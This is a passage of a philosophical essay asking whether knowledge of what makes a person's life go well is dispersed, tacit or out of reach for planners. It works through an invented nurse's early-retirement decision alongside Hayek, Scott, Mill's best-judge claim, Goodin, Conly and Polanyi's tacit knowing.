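# Is knowledge of what makes a person's life go well local and tacit?

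## The question and the terms it uses

Well-being, as philosophers use the word, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The old question of what it consists in is separate from the question of who can tell what is good for a person. Parents, doctors, employers and governments all act on views about what is good for other people, and those people often reply that they know best what is good for them. Two works from outside the philosophy of well-being made that reply more precise. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among its members, so no central authority can hold all of it. The political scientist James Scott (1998), in *Seeing Like a State*, traced the failure of large state schemes to planners who ignored what local people knew from practice. Whether people have this kind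 of knowledge about their own lives, and whether anyone else could acquire it, is a question for both ethics and the theory of knowledge.

Marta, an invented example, is 58 and has worked as a hospital nurse for thirty years. The hospital offers her early retirement, with a smaller pension now instead of a full one at 65. Its benefits office wants to advise her and has unusually detailed information about her. It holds her pay and pension history, her medical file and her answers to a yearly staff survey. Because she once signed up to a wellness scheme, it also holds her phone records, which show when she sleeps, how far she walks, whom she calls and for how long. The office compares her with nurses who retired earlier and concludes that she should take the offer. Marta hesitates. She would find it hard to say why, but she doesn't think she is being stupid.

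The benefits office is a planner, meaning any outside agent, whether a state, an expert, a firm or an AI system, that acts on a view of what is good for someone else. In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word almost as broadly, for people who must design plans for others, "from human-resource directors to bureaucrats to kings". They count a policy as paternalistic if the planner picks it to influence people's choices in a way that makes those same people better off, even if it forces no one. Someone at the hospital has to decide what happens if Marta never sends the form back, and such details have large effects. Thaler and Sunstein cite research on American retirement saving plans in which initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 percent once employers signed workers up automatically and let them opt out. So even a planner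 who doesn't want to control Marta needs some idea of what would be good for her.

### Dispersed, tacit and out of reach

"Only Marta knows what is good for Marta" can mean several things, and arguments on the subject often shift between them. Her knowledge may be dispersed, meaning that she has it and a planner lacks it. It may be tacit, meaning that she uses it but cannot fully put it into words. Or it may be out of reach, meaning that no outsider could obtain it by any method, including asking her, watching her or collecting records. The last claim is by far the strongest, and it does not follow from either of the others.

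Suppose Marta has promised her sister, who is losing her sight, that she will move in next door when she retires, and the planner has no record of the promise. This is a pure case of dispersed knowledge, since Marta could state it in one sentence and the planner lacks it because nobody asked. States have closed gaps of this sort on a large scale. In Scott's account, the premodern state knew very little about its subjects' wealth, landholdings or even identity. Officials then introduced permanent surnames, land surveys and population registers, which let them tax, conscript and relieve the poor far more precisely. Comparing Scott with Hayek, the political theorist Jacob Levy (2010) argues that Scott's planners often manage to learn much of what they need for administrative purposes.

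Levy adds the important qualification that they do it partly by reshaping society, and sometimes breaking it, until it is easier to know. If the benefits office cut Marta's options down to a few standard packages and recorded which one she ticked, it would gain a clear fact about her but lose most of what she might have told it.

Marta can tell within ten minutes of arriving on the ward whether the shift will leave her content or drained, but she cannot say what she is picking up on. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, wrote of "things that we know but cannot tell", and one of his examples is the human face. A witness may recognise a suspect at a glance, yet any description the witness gives would fit many other people. The British police of his day worked around this with a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features. The witness picked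 the nearest match for each feature, and the police combined the choices into a likeness of the face the witness could not describe. An analyst could try something similar with Marta by comparing her ratings of a few hundred shifts with the staff lists. The good shifts might turn out to be those with two particular colleagues and a slow first hour.

Polanyi acknowledges that the composite picture was only one clue among others and that even real photographs can fall short. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film of him walking. Still, part of the witness's tacit knowledge reached an outsider, which shows that other people can sometimes get knowledge that its holder can't put into words.

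The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* describes two obstacles to central planning in Hayek's later work. Some information is hard to acquire because it is widely dispersed, and some is impossible to acquire because it does not exist until buyers and sellers create it by dealing with one another. Marta's case may be similar to the second. If her feeling relieved or disoriented six months after leaving depends on what she makes of her days, there may be no fact yet for anybody to collect.

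But then Marta lacks the fact too. This is a problem for anyone who argues that the decision should be left to her because the fact is out of reach, since her authority was supposed to rest on something she knows. Showing both that she has the knowledge and that no outsider could obtain it takes a further argument. That argument might be that the knowledge goes out of date before she can pass it on, or that questioning her changes it.

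### Four things there are to know

"Her own good" also covers several kinds of knowledge. Hayek's paper opens by listing what a planner would need to run an economy: the relevant information, a given system of preferences, and complete knowledge of the available means. If the planner had all of these, he writes, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". The list applies fairly well to a single life, since Marta has circumstances, ends, and means to those ends. But a person choosing how to live also needs to know what an option would be like for her, which is not on the list.

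Marta's ends are the things she has reason to want for their own sake, such as being of use or having her sister's company. She looks much better placed to know them than an office with a staff survey, but her advantage is limited, because she may never have had to rank being useful against being with her sister until the letter arrived. Sunstein and Thaler (2003) go further in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, arguing that in many domains people lack clear or stable preferences. Patients are far more likely to accept an operation if they hear that 90 percent of those who have it are alive after five years than if they hear that 10 percent are dead. If wording can sway a decision about surgery that much, the wording of the hospital's letter could sway Marta's decision about retirement.

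Knowledge of Marta's circumstances is divided more evenly between her and the office. Knowledge of the particulars of person, time and place is local knowledge, and Marta has plenty of it about her family, her street and her ward. But the office has ten years of blood pressure readings that she has never looked at as a series. The benefits office mostly knows more than she does about means, such as pension rules, tax and survival tables, and Hayek himself allows that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge available. Each side therefore has some knowledge bearing on Marta's good that the other lacks.

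Marta may also know little about what retirement would be like, because she has nursed for her whole adult life and has never been retired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* contains a stock example of a more extreme case, an orphan monk who began his training at the earliest age and has led a very sheltered life. When he gets the chance to work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, he stays because he has no conception of either life. It is hard to treat his choice as good evidence that staying is best for him. Marta is nowhere near so sheltered, but her choice has a similar problem. Sunstein and Thaler suppose, as a first approximation, that people choose better where they have experience and good information, as with ice cream flavours, than where they have neither, as with medical treatments or investments. Choosing whether to retire is closer to choosing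 a medical treatment. The planner can consult thousands of people who have retired, though their experience may differ from what Marta's would be.

The claims that knowledge is dispersed, tacit or out of reach can therefore each be true of one of these objects and false of another. Marta might know her ends well and be able to state them, know her ward tacitly, know the pension rules poorly, and have only a guess about life after work.

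### What a planner would have to find out

How much a planner has to learn also depends on what well-being is. The term refers to what is good for a person in itself, and is usually contrasted with money. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) treats wealth as an instrumental good, valuable only for what it brings. The size of Marta's pension therefore doesn't by itself determine how well her life goes. Since Derek Parfit's 1984 work, most writers have sorted theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

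Hedonism is the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. A planner who accepted this would need to forecast how Marta would feel, hour by hour, over the rest of her life, with the offer and without it. Her opinions about retirement would matter only as evidence for the forecast, and her sleep records might be better evidence. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she liked while she lay plugged in and unaware of it. Most people feel that something would be missing from such a life. Similarly, a hedonist planner could count it a success if Marta was happy because she believed her old ward was thriving, even though it had closed.

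On a desire theory a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. What a planner must discover then varies with the version:

- If present desires count, the planner can simply ask her. But after a bad night shift Marta wants to quit on the spot, and few people think that a mood of that kind fixes what is best for her.
- If desires over a whole life count, with priority for those about its general shape, the planner needs to know which of her wants are of that deeper sort and how she would order them.
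- If the desires that count are those she would have with full information, the planner must work out what a better-informed Marta would want. Marta cannot simply report this, because she isn't that person.

The informed version of the desire theory also requires that a person actually have a desire before fulfilling it can benefit her. A planner who gives Marta something she would want if she knew more, but does not want now, is relying on some objective standard of her good rather than on the desire theory.

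Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, make a life better even when the benefit is not just pleasure or fulfilled desire. The planner would need the correct list and an estimate of how much of each item retirement would add or take away. Marta has no special access to the list. Anyone drawing one up has to rely on reflective judgement, and hers may be no better than a stranger's. She does have better information about some of the items, since call records show how long a conversation lasted but not whether the caller is a friend. Her attitudes also matter if, as some theorists add, a good benefits a person only when she enjoys or wants it. If living by one's own informed choices is on the list, a planner that decided for Marta, even correctly, would still deprive her of that good.

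None of these theories settles whether a planner may act on what it knows. A person could accept a demanding objective list and still believe that nobody should ever impose it on an adult.

### Where the question comes from

Scott's book is about disasters, among them Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers into planned villages. He thinks a full-scale disaster requires an administrative simplification of society, an overconfident faith in rational design, an authoritarian state, and a civil society too weak to resist. The planners he describes provided for people's needs in set amounts of housing, farmland and clean water, and ignored their tastes, history and values. They also excluded what he calls mētis, the practical know-how that comes only from experience in a particular setting. Some of these planners claimed to know other people's ends as well as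 how to farm. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, held that through education and leadership "people can be helped to understand both their own needs" and the means of meeting them. Good Authority's *What can you learn from a book about a historical policy in Tanzania* quotes this remark alongside the lost houses and the food crisis that followed.

Hayek's case against central planning seems narrower because it concerns the use of resources, but he describes those resources as serving "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", which is already a claim about people's good. The economist Bradford DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, read Scott's book as the last stage of the long fight against central planning by Hayek's school, the Austrian economists. Scott denied that he was making a case for unfettered markets. He argued that large-scale capitalism flattens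 local variety as much as the state does, though for capitalists the simplification has to be profitable. His argument is one reason to count firms among the planners.

Neither man's evidence applies directly to Marta. A farmer who misjudges his soil finds out at harvest, and a merchant who charges too much finds out when nobody buys. Marta could choose the wrong option and live with it for thirty years without any comparable sign of her mistake, and the benefits office would be no better able to notice it.

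## Mill's argument that each person is the best judge of their own interests

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended the reply that Marta would like to give the benefits office. He argued that society has no authority over conduct that affects nobody else's interests, so long as the person is an adult of ordinary understanding. Other people may advise him, warn him and even press their advice on him when he doesn't want it, but "he himself is the final judge". On this view, the benefits office may tell Marta as often as it likes that the offer is good for her, but it may not decide for her on that ground.

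The part of the argument about knowledge takes up only a few sentences of chapter 4. It rests on what is now usually called the best-judge claim, that a competent adult judges their own interests better than others can. Mill argues that the person cares most about how their own life goes, that they have far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances, and that anyone who overrules them must rely on general presumptions. Each of these reasons could be true without the others, and some are stronger than others.

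### Interest, knowledge and presumptions

Mill thinks that, except in cases of strong personal attachment, other people's interest in a person's well-being is trifling compared with the person's own. He had already put great weight on this in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848). There he grants that a government may have better access to information and can hire the best talent available, but he still expects it to do most things worse than the people concerned, because nothing makes up for "an inferior interest in the result". Mill's point holds however much data the office has, because Marta's phone records do not make it care about her. The hospital may also have an interest of its own, if the smaller pension saves it money.

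But people can care about an answer and still get it wrong. Doctors generally avoid treating their own children, though they care about them deeply. Mill's exception for close attachments also covers Marta's sister, who cares a great deal and may see things that Marta does not.

Mill writes that "the most ordinary man or woman has means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's, but only about that person's own feelings and circumstances. The claim doesn't cover pension law or how the person will feel next year. Mill also claims only that people have the means of knowledge. They can have all the evidence and still misread it, and psychologists have since tested how often they do. His premise gives the most support to Marta's judgment of what she feels now and what her days are like, and much less to her judgment of how she would feel after a year at home.

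Mill thinks the presumptions may be false, and that even those that are true in general are "as likely as not" to be wrong about a particular person. He gives no evidence for that estimate. Suppose 70 of every 100 nurses who took an offer like Marta's were better off for it, and the office knows nothing else relevant about her. A rule requiring every nurse to take the offer would then be right 70 times in 100. Nurses deciding entirely for themselves would do better than the rule only if more than 70 in 100 chose correctly, and it is not obvious that they would.

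Mill's policy is different because he allows advice. The office could tell each nurse the figure and let her depart from it if she knows something it leaves out, such as a promise to a sister. If all mistakes are equally bad, this does better than the rule as long as the nurses who depart from the figure are right more than half the time. That requirement is much easier to meet, and this seems to me the best argument for Mill's conclusion from his premises.

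Later in the chapter Mill gives what he calls the strongest argument, that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". His examples are mostly about motives. Spain in his day permitted only Roman Catholic public worship, and the Puritans suppressed music, dancing and the theatre where they had the power. These lawmakers went wrong because they followed their own tastes, so knowing more about Protestants or dancers would not have changed their decisions.

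### The argument from individuality

Mill also has an argument for leaving people alone that does not depend on their being right. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, he defends individuality, the free development of different characters through different ways of living. In *The Arguments of On Liberty*, the philosopher Piers Norris Turner (2020) distinguishes this defence from the best-judge claim by what each can justify. He calls the defence of individuality educative because it concerns how freedom affects people's growth. He places the best-judge claim in what he calls Mill's organisational thinking, on which each decision should go to whoever is most competent to make it.

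The educative argument supports only a presumption against interference, which a large enough benefit could outweigh. Mill wants an absolute ban on coercing competent adults for their own good, and on Turner's reading only the claim about competence could justify this. A rational adult would always have to be more likely than anyone else to decide well about their own good. Turner calls this "contentious, to say the least", but he thinks other texts confirm that Mill held this view. Mill argued in the same way that central government should leave purely local business to local authorities, and that one "civilised" country should keep out of another's internal affairs, since it has no chance of properly understanding them.

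Mill used the same test of competence to propose extra votes for the educated, so it can count against ordinary people as well as for them. Anyone who bases Marta's authority on her competence must accept that evidence could take that authority away. Turner believes that Mill could give up the absolute ban in light of modern psychology and still keep the educative argument. The remaining case would be weaker but much harder to refute. In the *Principles*, Mill says that even a government containing all the most able people in the nation should leave a large share of affairs to those directly concerned, because managing them exercises judgement and self-control. Building a better planner would not answer that argument. However, the argument gives no reason to think that Marta is right, since a person can learn as much from a bad choice as from a good one.

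### The unsafe bridge

Chapter 5 of *On Liberty* contains the case that later writers on paternalism quote most often. A public officer sees a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says the officer may seize the man and turn him back. He denies that this really infringes the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river.

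Mill concedes a lot here, because the officer knows something important to the man's good that the man does not. The best-judge claim therefore cannot cover facts about the outside world. A competent person is the best judge only once they have the relevant information that others can readily supply. Mill applies the same idea to poisons. The law may require a warning label, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the product is poisonous, but it should not demand a doctor's certificate in every case.

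When harm is possible but not certain, Mill thinks that nobody but the person can judge whether the reason for taking the risk is good enough. Others should then warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think. The officer in the bridge case can also assume that the man wants to stay out of the river, because almost everyone does. Suppose the benefits office notices that Marta has missed a tax rule that will take a third of her smaller pension. The bridge case gives the office good reason to tell her, but not to decide for her. There is plenty of time for a warning, and Mill leaves it to her to judge how much a third of that pension matters beside living next to her sister.

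Antal Szerletics, in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, describes the usual reading of this passage, which makes Mill a forerunner of the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Feinberg separated hard paternalism, which protects competent adults from their voluntary choices, from soft paternalism, which steps in only when a choice is substantially non-voluntary or when someone needs time to find out whether it is. Stopping the man on the bridge is soft paternalism because he lacks a crucial fact. Szerletics doubts that the line is so firm. Voluntariness comes in degrees, and Feinberg himself used a sliding scale that varies with the size and risk of the harm. A planner allowed to set the threshold high enough could treat almost any worrying choice as non-voluntary.

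### Where Mill gives the claim up

The *Principles* calls the maxim that people judge their own interests best "unquestionably sound as a general rule" and then gives five classes of exception. Some of these don't depend on people misjudging their own interests. Mill thinks that shareholders who have to act through directors hardly manage the business themselves any more than they would if the state ran it, and that people who give to charity are dealing with other people's interests. He also imagines factory workers who all know that a nine-hour day would suit them better than a ten-hour one. Each would gain by working the extra hour while the others stopped at nine, so they might need a law to get the shorter day.

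Another exception covers people who cannot judge for themselves, such as young children. Mill objects strongly to putting women in this class, as the Factory Acts of his day did when they restricted women's hours along with children's.

The exception that bears on Marta concerns a person who tries to decide irrevocably now what will be best for them at some distant time. Mill says the presumption in favour of a person's own judgement holds only where that judgement is "grounded on actual, and especially on present, personal experience". His main example is marriage, which the law of his time made very hard to leave. If Marta cannot return to the ward once she has signed, the exception fits her rather well, because thirty years of nursing qualify her to judge staying much better than leaving.

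Mill wants the law to be wary of enforcing such contracts, to insist on foresight and deliberation, and to release people who make a good enough case to an impartial authority. He doesn't want an official to choose the husband. The hospital could do something similar by letting nurses come back within a year, without having to judge whether retirement is good for Marta.

Mill appeals to experience again in "What Utilitarianism Is", the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). To tell whether one pleasure is better than another in quality as well as quantity, he relies on the preference of competent judges, people who have experienced both. He holds that if all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, regardless of any feeling that they ought to, that pleasure is the more desirable. By this standard, a retired nurse is a competent judge between working life and retirement, but Marta is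 not yet one.

Mill's competent judges test does not flatly contradict *On Liberty*, because it ranks kinds of pleasure, not the options open to one person, and gives the judges no power over anyone. But it means that Mill did not think people automatically know which goods are best for them, so the benefits office could reasonably tell Marta to talk to some retired nurses.

### Goodin's four versions

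Defenders of the claim that each person is the best judge of their own interests often retreat from one version of it to another when criticized. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2010) identifies four versions in *Liberalism and the best-judge principle*. The boldest is that each person is the only judge of their own interests, because they have privileged access to their own mental states. Goodin thinks this is too strong. It amounts to saying that other people cannot have this knowledge, but Marta's case has already shown that this does not follow from the knowledge being hers.

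A second version, the sole-liability principle, holds that others may judge Marta's interests, perhaps better than she does, but her own judgment should count because she alone will suffer if it is wrong. Goodin finds this convincing for a small class of goods that a person can have only by seeing them as good. John Locke argued that forced worship saves nobody, since salvation requires sincere belief, and Goodin adds that a friendship has a poor basis if you made up with someone because your mother or your lawyer told you to. With other goods, the chooser is usually not the only one who suffers from a mistake. A driver who misjudges the distance when passing a tractor also injures the people in the oncoming car.

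Under the sole-responsibility principle, people should judge for themselves because they will have only themselves to blame. Goodin replies that this would justify making people choose, whereas the values behind the principle, such as dignity and autonomy, justify only letting them choose. He also cites psychological evidence that many people will accept a worse outcome to avoid being responsible for a bad one, so making them responsible changes what they choose. For example, a nurse might stay at work merely because nobody could blame her for it.

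Goodin treats the best-judge principle as an empirical generalisation that people usually, though not always, judge their own interests more accurately than others do. He thinks it fails in fairly predictable cases. Weak-willed people revise their view of their interests to match what they have managed to do. People handle probabilities badly and assume that "it will never happen to me". They also find it hard to identify with the old person they will become, which is a problem when they compare pensions.

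Goodin argues that public officials judge better in such cases because they have no stake in the matter, plan from statistics, and take a longer view. He adds that elections would stop them straying too far from what citizens want. I find the claim about officials more persuasive than the claim about elections. An official is free of Marta's temptation to put off thinking about being 80, but having no stake is also what Mill meant by an inferior interest in the result. And the voters who are supposed to correct the officials are the same people whose judgement Goodin has questioned.

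His more lasting point is that the claim supports two recommendations, which are to ask people what is good for them and to leave them to act on it. The first can be sound when the second is not, as with smokers who have repeatedly tried to stop. Their failed attempts are better evidence of what they want than the cigarettes they buy. Someone could completely trust a smoker's account of her own good and still doubt that she will act on it.

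### The wearer and the shoemaker

Similarly, a person may know their own ends best without knowing the best means to them. The philosopher John Dewey, in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), compared citizens to the wearer of a shoe, who knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows better how to fix it. Dewey was explaining why experts cannot govern well without hearing from the public. Aristotle made a related point in book III, chapter 11 of the *Politics*, when he asked whether ordinary people are fit to judge their rulers. He said that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does, and that a guest judges a dinner better than the cook does.

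Applied to a whole life, the comparison gives Marta authority over her ends and the benefits office authority over pensions and tax. In the *Principles*, Mill likewise separates judging means from judging ends. He trusts people who do a job to find better means than the government would, and for goods that satisfy felt wants he allows "no appeal from the person who feels them". He makes an exception for education, arguing that those who most need it often feel the need least: "The uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation."

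The wearer of a shoe has special authority on whether it fits because the wearer can feel it pinch. Diabetes can destroy the feeling in a patient's feet, and the patient may then walk about in a shoe that is rubbing a wound into the skin. A nurse who sees the wound first isn't correcting the patient's ends, since the patient wants healthy feet as much as anyone does. But the patient no longer has the feeling that gave them special authority about the shoe.

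Retirement raises a different difficulty, because Marta has never been retired and cannot judge it from experience. The office also cannot always limit itself to advising on the means to her ends. To recommend a pension, it has to assume how much she would give up now for security at 85, and that is a judgement about her ends.

### Stephen, Hart and Conly

The lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen attacked Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). He objected, in a passage Szerletics quotes, that the most important part of what people do "regards both ourselves and others", so little conduct is purely personal. Mill had already agreed that self-harm hurts families and sometimes society, and he allowed punishment where it breaks a definite duty, as when a policeman is drunk at work. Stephen's objection does not refute Mill's claim that each person is the best judge of their own interests. Marta's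 retirement affects her whole ward, but that doesn't mean the ward knows better than she does what is good for her.

Stephen's other objection does bear on Mill's argument. Mill allows people to coerce children, and what he calls backward societies, for their own good. Stephen points out that maturity is a matter of degree, and that some people are wiser at fifteen than others at thirty. He asks why wiser adults may not then coerce more foolish ones. I think he is right that competence does not change sharply at the age of majority. The best reply is that the people who decide who is competent may judge badly. The lawmakers who classed grown women with children also believed that they were only recognising a difference in capacity. A fixed age that leaves some foolish adults free may do less harm than a flexible standard controlled by people who think themselves wiser. Mill adds that society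 has had each person's whole childhood to teach them to act sensibly, and has itself to blame if it fails with many of them.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart shared much of Mill's liberalism but thought his opposition to paternalism too strict. In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), Hart observed that people had largely lost faith in the idea that individuals know their own interests best. He noted that people may choose without reflection, in pursuit of passing desires, or under pressures too subtle to prove in court. He suggested that Mill had given the ordinary person the psychology of a middle-aged man whose desires are fairly settled and who knows what makes him happy.

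Much of Hart's list falls under Mill's exception for people in no state to reflect, and cooling-off periods or a second conversation would address much of the rest. In *Mill versus Paternalism*, the philosopher Richard Arneson (1980) resisted even that much compromise. He regarded Feinberg's position as a severe hedging of Mill's ban on paternalism and argued that the original, on its best interpretation, can answer its recent critics. Marta closely resembles the man Hart describes. Her desires are settled, and she knows what makes her happy on a ward. She is still unsure about retirement, so Mill's picture of the mind can be accurate about someone who doesn't know which choice would be better for her.

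Sarah Conly goes furthest. Her book *Against Autonomy* (2013) defends coercive paternalism, meaning laws that simply remove bad options, such as a ban on cigarettes. She does not dispute people's ends. Her claim is that predictable errors of reasoning lead them to choose means that defeat those ends, and that education has not cured the errors. Gentle steering is too weak, in her view, and no more respectful than a ban. She sets conditions on such laws:

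- The activity must really conflict with the person's own long-term ends.
- The law must work.
- It must do more good than harm.
- No more efficient measure may be available.

Critics usually reply that legislators reason badly too, which is true, but a committee drafting a rule in advance is not craving a cigarette while it decides. Conly's first condition is the more serious obstacle, because it requires the planner to know people's long-term ends and how they rank them. This is nearly as easy with smoking as it was on the bridge. Most smokers want to avoid an early death, many say they wish they could stop, and smoking offers little to outweigh this. But some smokers who know the risks may value the pleasure enough to accept them, and a ban overrides them too. The condition will hardly ever hold for a decision like Marta's, since both staying and leaving serve things she cares about. I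 think Conly has a good case against an absolute ban on paternalism, but it covers only choices where nearly everyone shares the end and the facts clearly favour one option. That leaves out most of the choices people agonise over.

### Deferring to people who may be wrong

In *Well-Being Policy* (2015), the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius ask which conception of well-being a government should use when it tries to make people's lives go better. They argue that it should generally go by what the people concerned value, even if some objective theory of well-being is true and those people have it wrong. They call this view pragmatic subjectivism. It is pragmatic because it is a rule for policy and leaves open the philosophical question of what well-being is. They defend it largely on grounds of respect, because helping someone on terms that are foreign to them imposes on them.

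They give values priority over mere preferences. Marta's belief that a good life includes being of use is a value, while whatever she would tick after a bad night shift is a preference. So the office may sometimes go against what she says she wants on a given morning, but only for the sake of something she cares about more.

This gives up the best-judge claim but keeps much of the deference that Mill wanted from it, so the failures Goodin lists do not refute it. The obvious worry is about values that grew out of oppression. Szerletics mentions the much-discussed example of a woman under the Taliban who, after years of repression, seems to accept her subordinate place in the family willingly. A planner who defers to her values may be deferring to the people who repressed her, but to override her values the planner needs some way of telling which ones are really hers. Szerletics points out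 that the same person can count as autonomous on one theory and not on another.

The difficulty in Marta's case is more ordinary. The benefits office would have to learn how much being useful matters to her compared with living next door to her sister, and its yearly staff survey has never included a question about this.

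## Tacit knowledge: knowing more than one can say

The benefits office could add that question to next year's survey, but Marta might be unable to answer it. She knows that being useful matters to her, and she notices at once when she hasn't been useful during a day on the ward. If the office asked how much it matters, or what in a day makes her useful, she would probably tell a story about a patient. If most of what Marta knows about her own good is tacit in this way, no form will collect it, and that would be a much better reason to leave the decision to her than the fact that nobody has asked.

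### From the clues to the whole

Polanyi begins with skills. He writes that he can know how to ride a bicycle or swim without being able to tell how he keeps his balance or stays afloat. Physics can explain how a cyclist balances. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given angle of lean θ the turn that keeps the rider up has the radius r = v² / (g tan θ), where v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At half the speed, the turn must have a quarter of the radius. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and being told the rule does not keep a beginner upright.

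Polanyi's *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) describes tacit knowing as the act of putting clues together into a whole. A person relies on the clues, which Polanyi calls the proximal term, while attending to the whole, which he calls the distal term. When Marta walks onto the ward, she attends to how the shift will go, and her clues may be the noise at the desk, the state of the linen trolley and the way a colleague says good morning.

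On Polanyi's account, Marta's trouble is more than a poor vocabulary. People can tell what they know by attending to it, but are unsure or ignorant of what they know only by relying on it for something else. Turning one's whole attention to a single clue destroys its meaning, just as a pianist who starts to watch his fingers stumbles. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) distinguish tacit knowledge that a new question can bring out from tacit knowledge that people can state only in a form that no longer works. Their proof is about a computer memory they designed and shows nothing about nurses, but the distinction is useful. A well-chosen question might get Marta to mention the linen trolley, but it might also fix her attention on the trolley so that she can no longer tell what kind of day it will be.

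### Knowing how and knowing that

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle reached a similar distinction by a different argument. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he separated knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He argued against the assumption that anyone who acts intelligently must first consult a rule. People can consult a rule well or badly, so if doing it well required consulting another rule first, nobody could ever start.

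Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in "Knowing How" (2001) that know-how is knowledge of facts. They argue from grammar that to know where to park is to know, of some place, that one can park there, and likewise to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for oneself to swim. But a non-swimmer at the poolside can point to a swimmer, think correctly "that is a way for me to swim", and still not know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that someone who can swim grasps the same fact under what they call a practical mode of presentation. Critics think this phrase presupposes the skill that the analysis was supposed to explain.

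The dispute makes almost no difference to what anyone can write down. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, the swimmer can express the fact she knows only by showing it and saying "like this", and a manual containing those words wouldn't teach anyone to swim. Ryle's view doesn't rule out describing skills, as the formula for the bicycle shows. Stanley and Williamson's reply does matter to the benefits office in one way. If Marta's knack for judging a shift is knowledge of facts about her and her ward, somebody else might come to know those facts in another way.

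### Why people can't say it

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorted tacit knowledge by what stops people from telling it. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could tell but haven't, because they keep it secret, assume everyone knows it, or don't realise it matters. In the 1970s Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser and found that none succeeded from written sources without contact with people who had built one. Marta eats lunch with two of the porters every Thursday, the only hour of her week when she reliably laughs. She could tell the office this in one sentence, but it would never occur to her that a pension adviser might want to know.

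Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. Nobody can calculate the radius of a turn fast enough to balance a bicycle by rule, but Collins argued that a rider might manage it on the Moon, where the bicycle would topple more slowly. Only the limits of human bodies and brains stop us from riding by rule. Marta can tell from her legs at four in the afternoon whether she can manage another late shift that week, but she can't describe how the tiredness that a night's sleep will cure differs from the tiredness that ends in a week off sick.

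Collins's collective tacit knowledge exists in the practices of a community, and a person has it by taking part. Cycling in city traffic takes balance, but the rider must also understand what a driver's glance means, which varies from city to city. Marta knows how a nurse can leave the ward in a hard winter without her colleagues feeling deserted. She also knows whether a retired nurse who drops in for coffee is welcome or a nuisance, which matters if she is thinking of retiring. No colleague could write out these rules, and they will change as the staff changes. Collins thought this kind of knowledge was the real barrier for machines, because they take no part in social life, but he wrote that before language models had learned a great deal of social custom from text.

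### The argument from bad reasons

The argument that knowledge of one's own good is tacit goes roughly like this. People recognise what suits them, whether a flat, a job or a companion, but they give thin or mistaken reasons for it. When they have to work out their reasons before judging, they judge worse. So their reasons leave out whatever guided their better judgements, and an outsider who collects only those reasons will miss it too.

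The claim that people give mistaken reasons comes mainly from the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They proposed that people explain their own thinking by judging which causes would be plausible, not by looking inward. In their best-known experiment, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to take the pair furthest to the right. The shoppers said they chose it for its quality and denied that its position had influenced them.

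Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), think the shoppers were telling the truth. Suppose a shopper goes from left to right and switches to each new pair if it seems no worse than the last. She will end up with the right-hand pair even though she is choosing by quality. Newell and Shanks also cite later research in which people explained their own responses better than observers did. That undermines Nisbett and Wilson's stronger claim that a person's account of herself is no better than a stranger's, so it is good news for Marta.

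### Jam and posters

The evidence that giving reasons makes judgements worse comes mainly from two experiments. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The psychologists Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe the procedure in a teaching video. Each student tasted five jams, which trained tasters had ranked from first to near the bottom of a long list. Some students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The experimenter threw these sheets away, and everyone rated the jams in private from 1 to 9.

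The ratings of students who hadn't analysed their reasons correlated 0.55 with the experts' ranking, while the correlation for those who had was only 0.11, or almost no relationship. In a second study, Wilson and Schooler had 243 students choose college courses. Analysing reasons again lowered agreement with expert opinion, and so did rating every feature of every course. Expert opinion here meant evaluations by other students.

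The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by Newell and Shanks, gives three reasons for caution. Students may lack words for flavours that professional tasters have learned to describe. They may also have adjusted their ratings to fit the reasons they had just given, to look consistent. Most of them tasted all five jams before writing anything, so their memories of the flavours may have blurred. In an early version of the study, five students who wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam agreed more closely with the experts, though five people are too few to prove much.

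The jam study has a more basic problem as evidence about a person's good. A student who likes the 32nd-best jam has made no mistake if he is the one who will eat it. Wilson saw this, so in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle et al., 1993), he and his colleagues let people judge their own choices.

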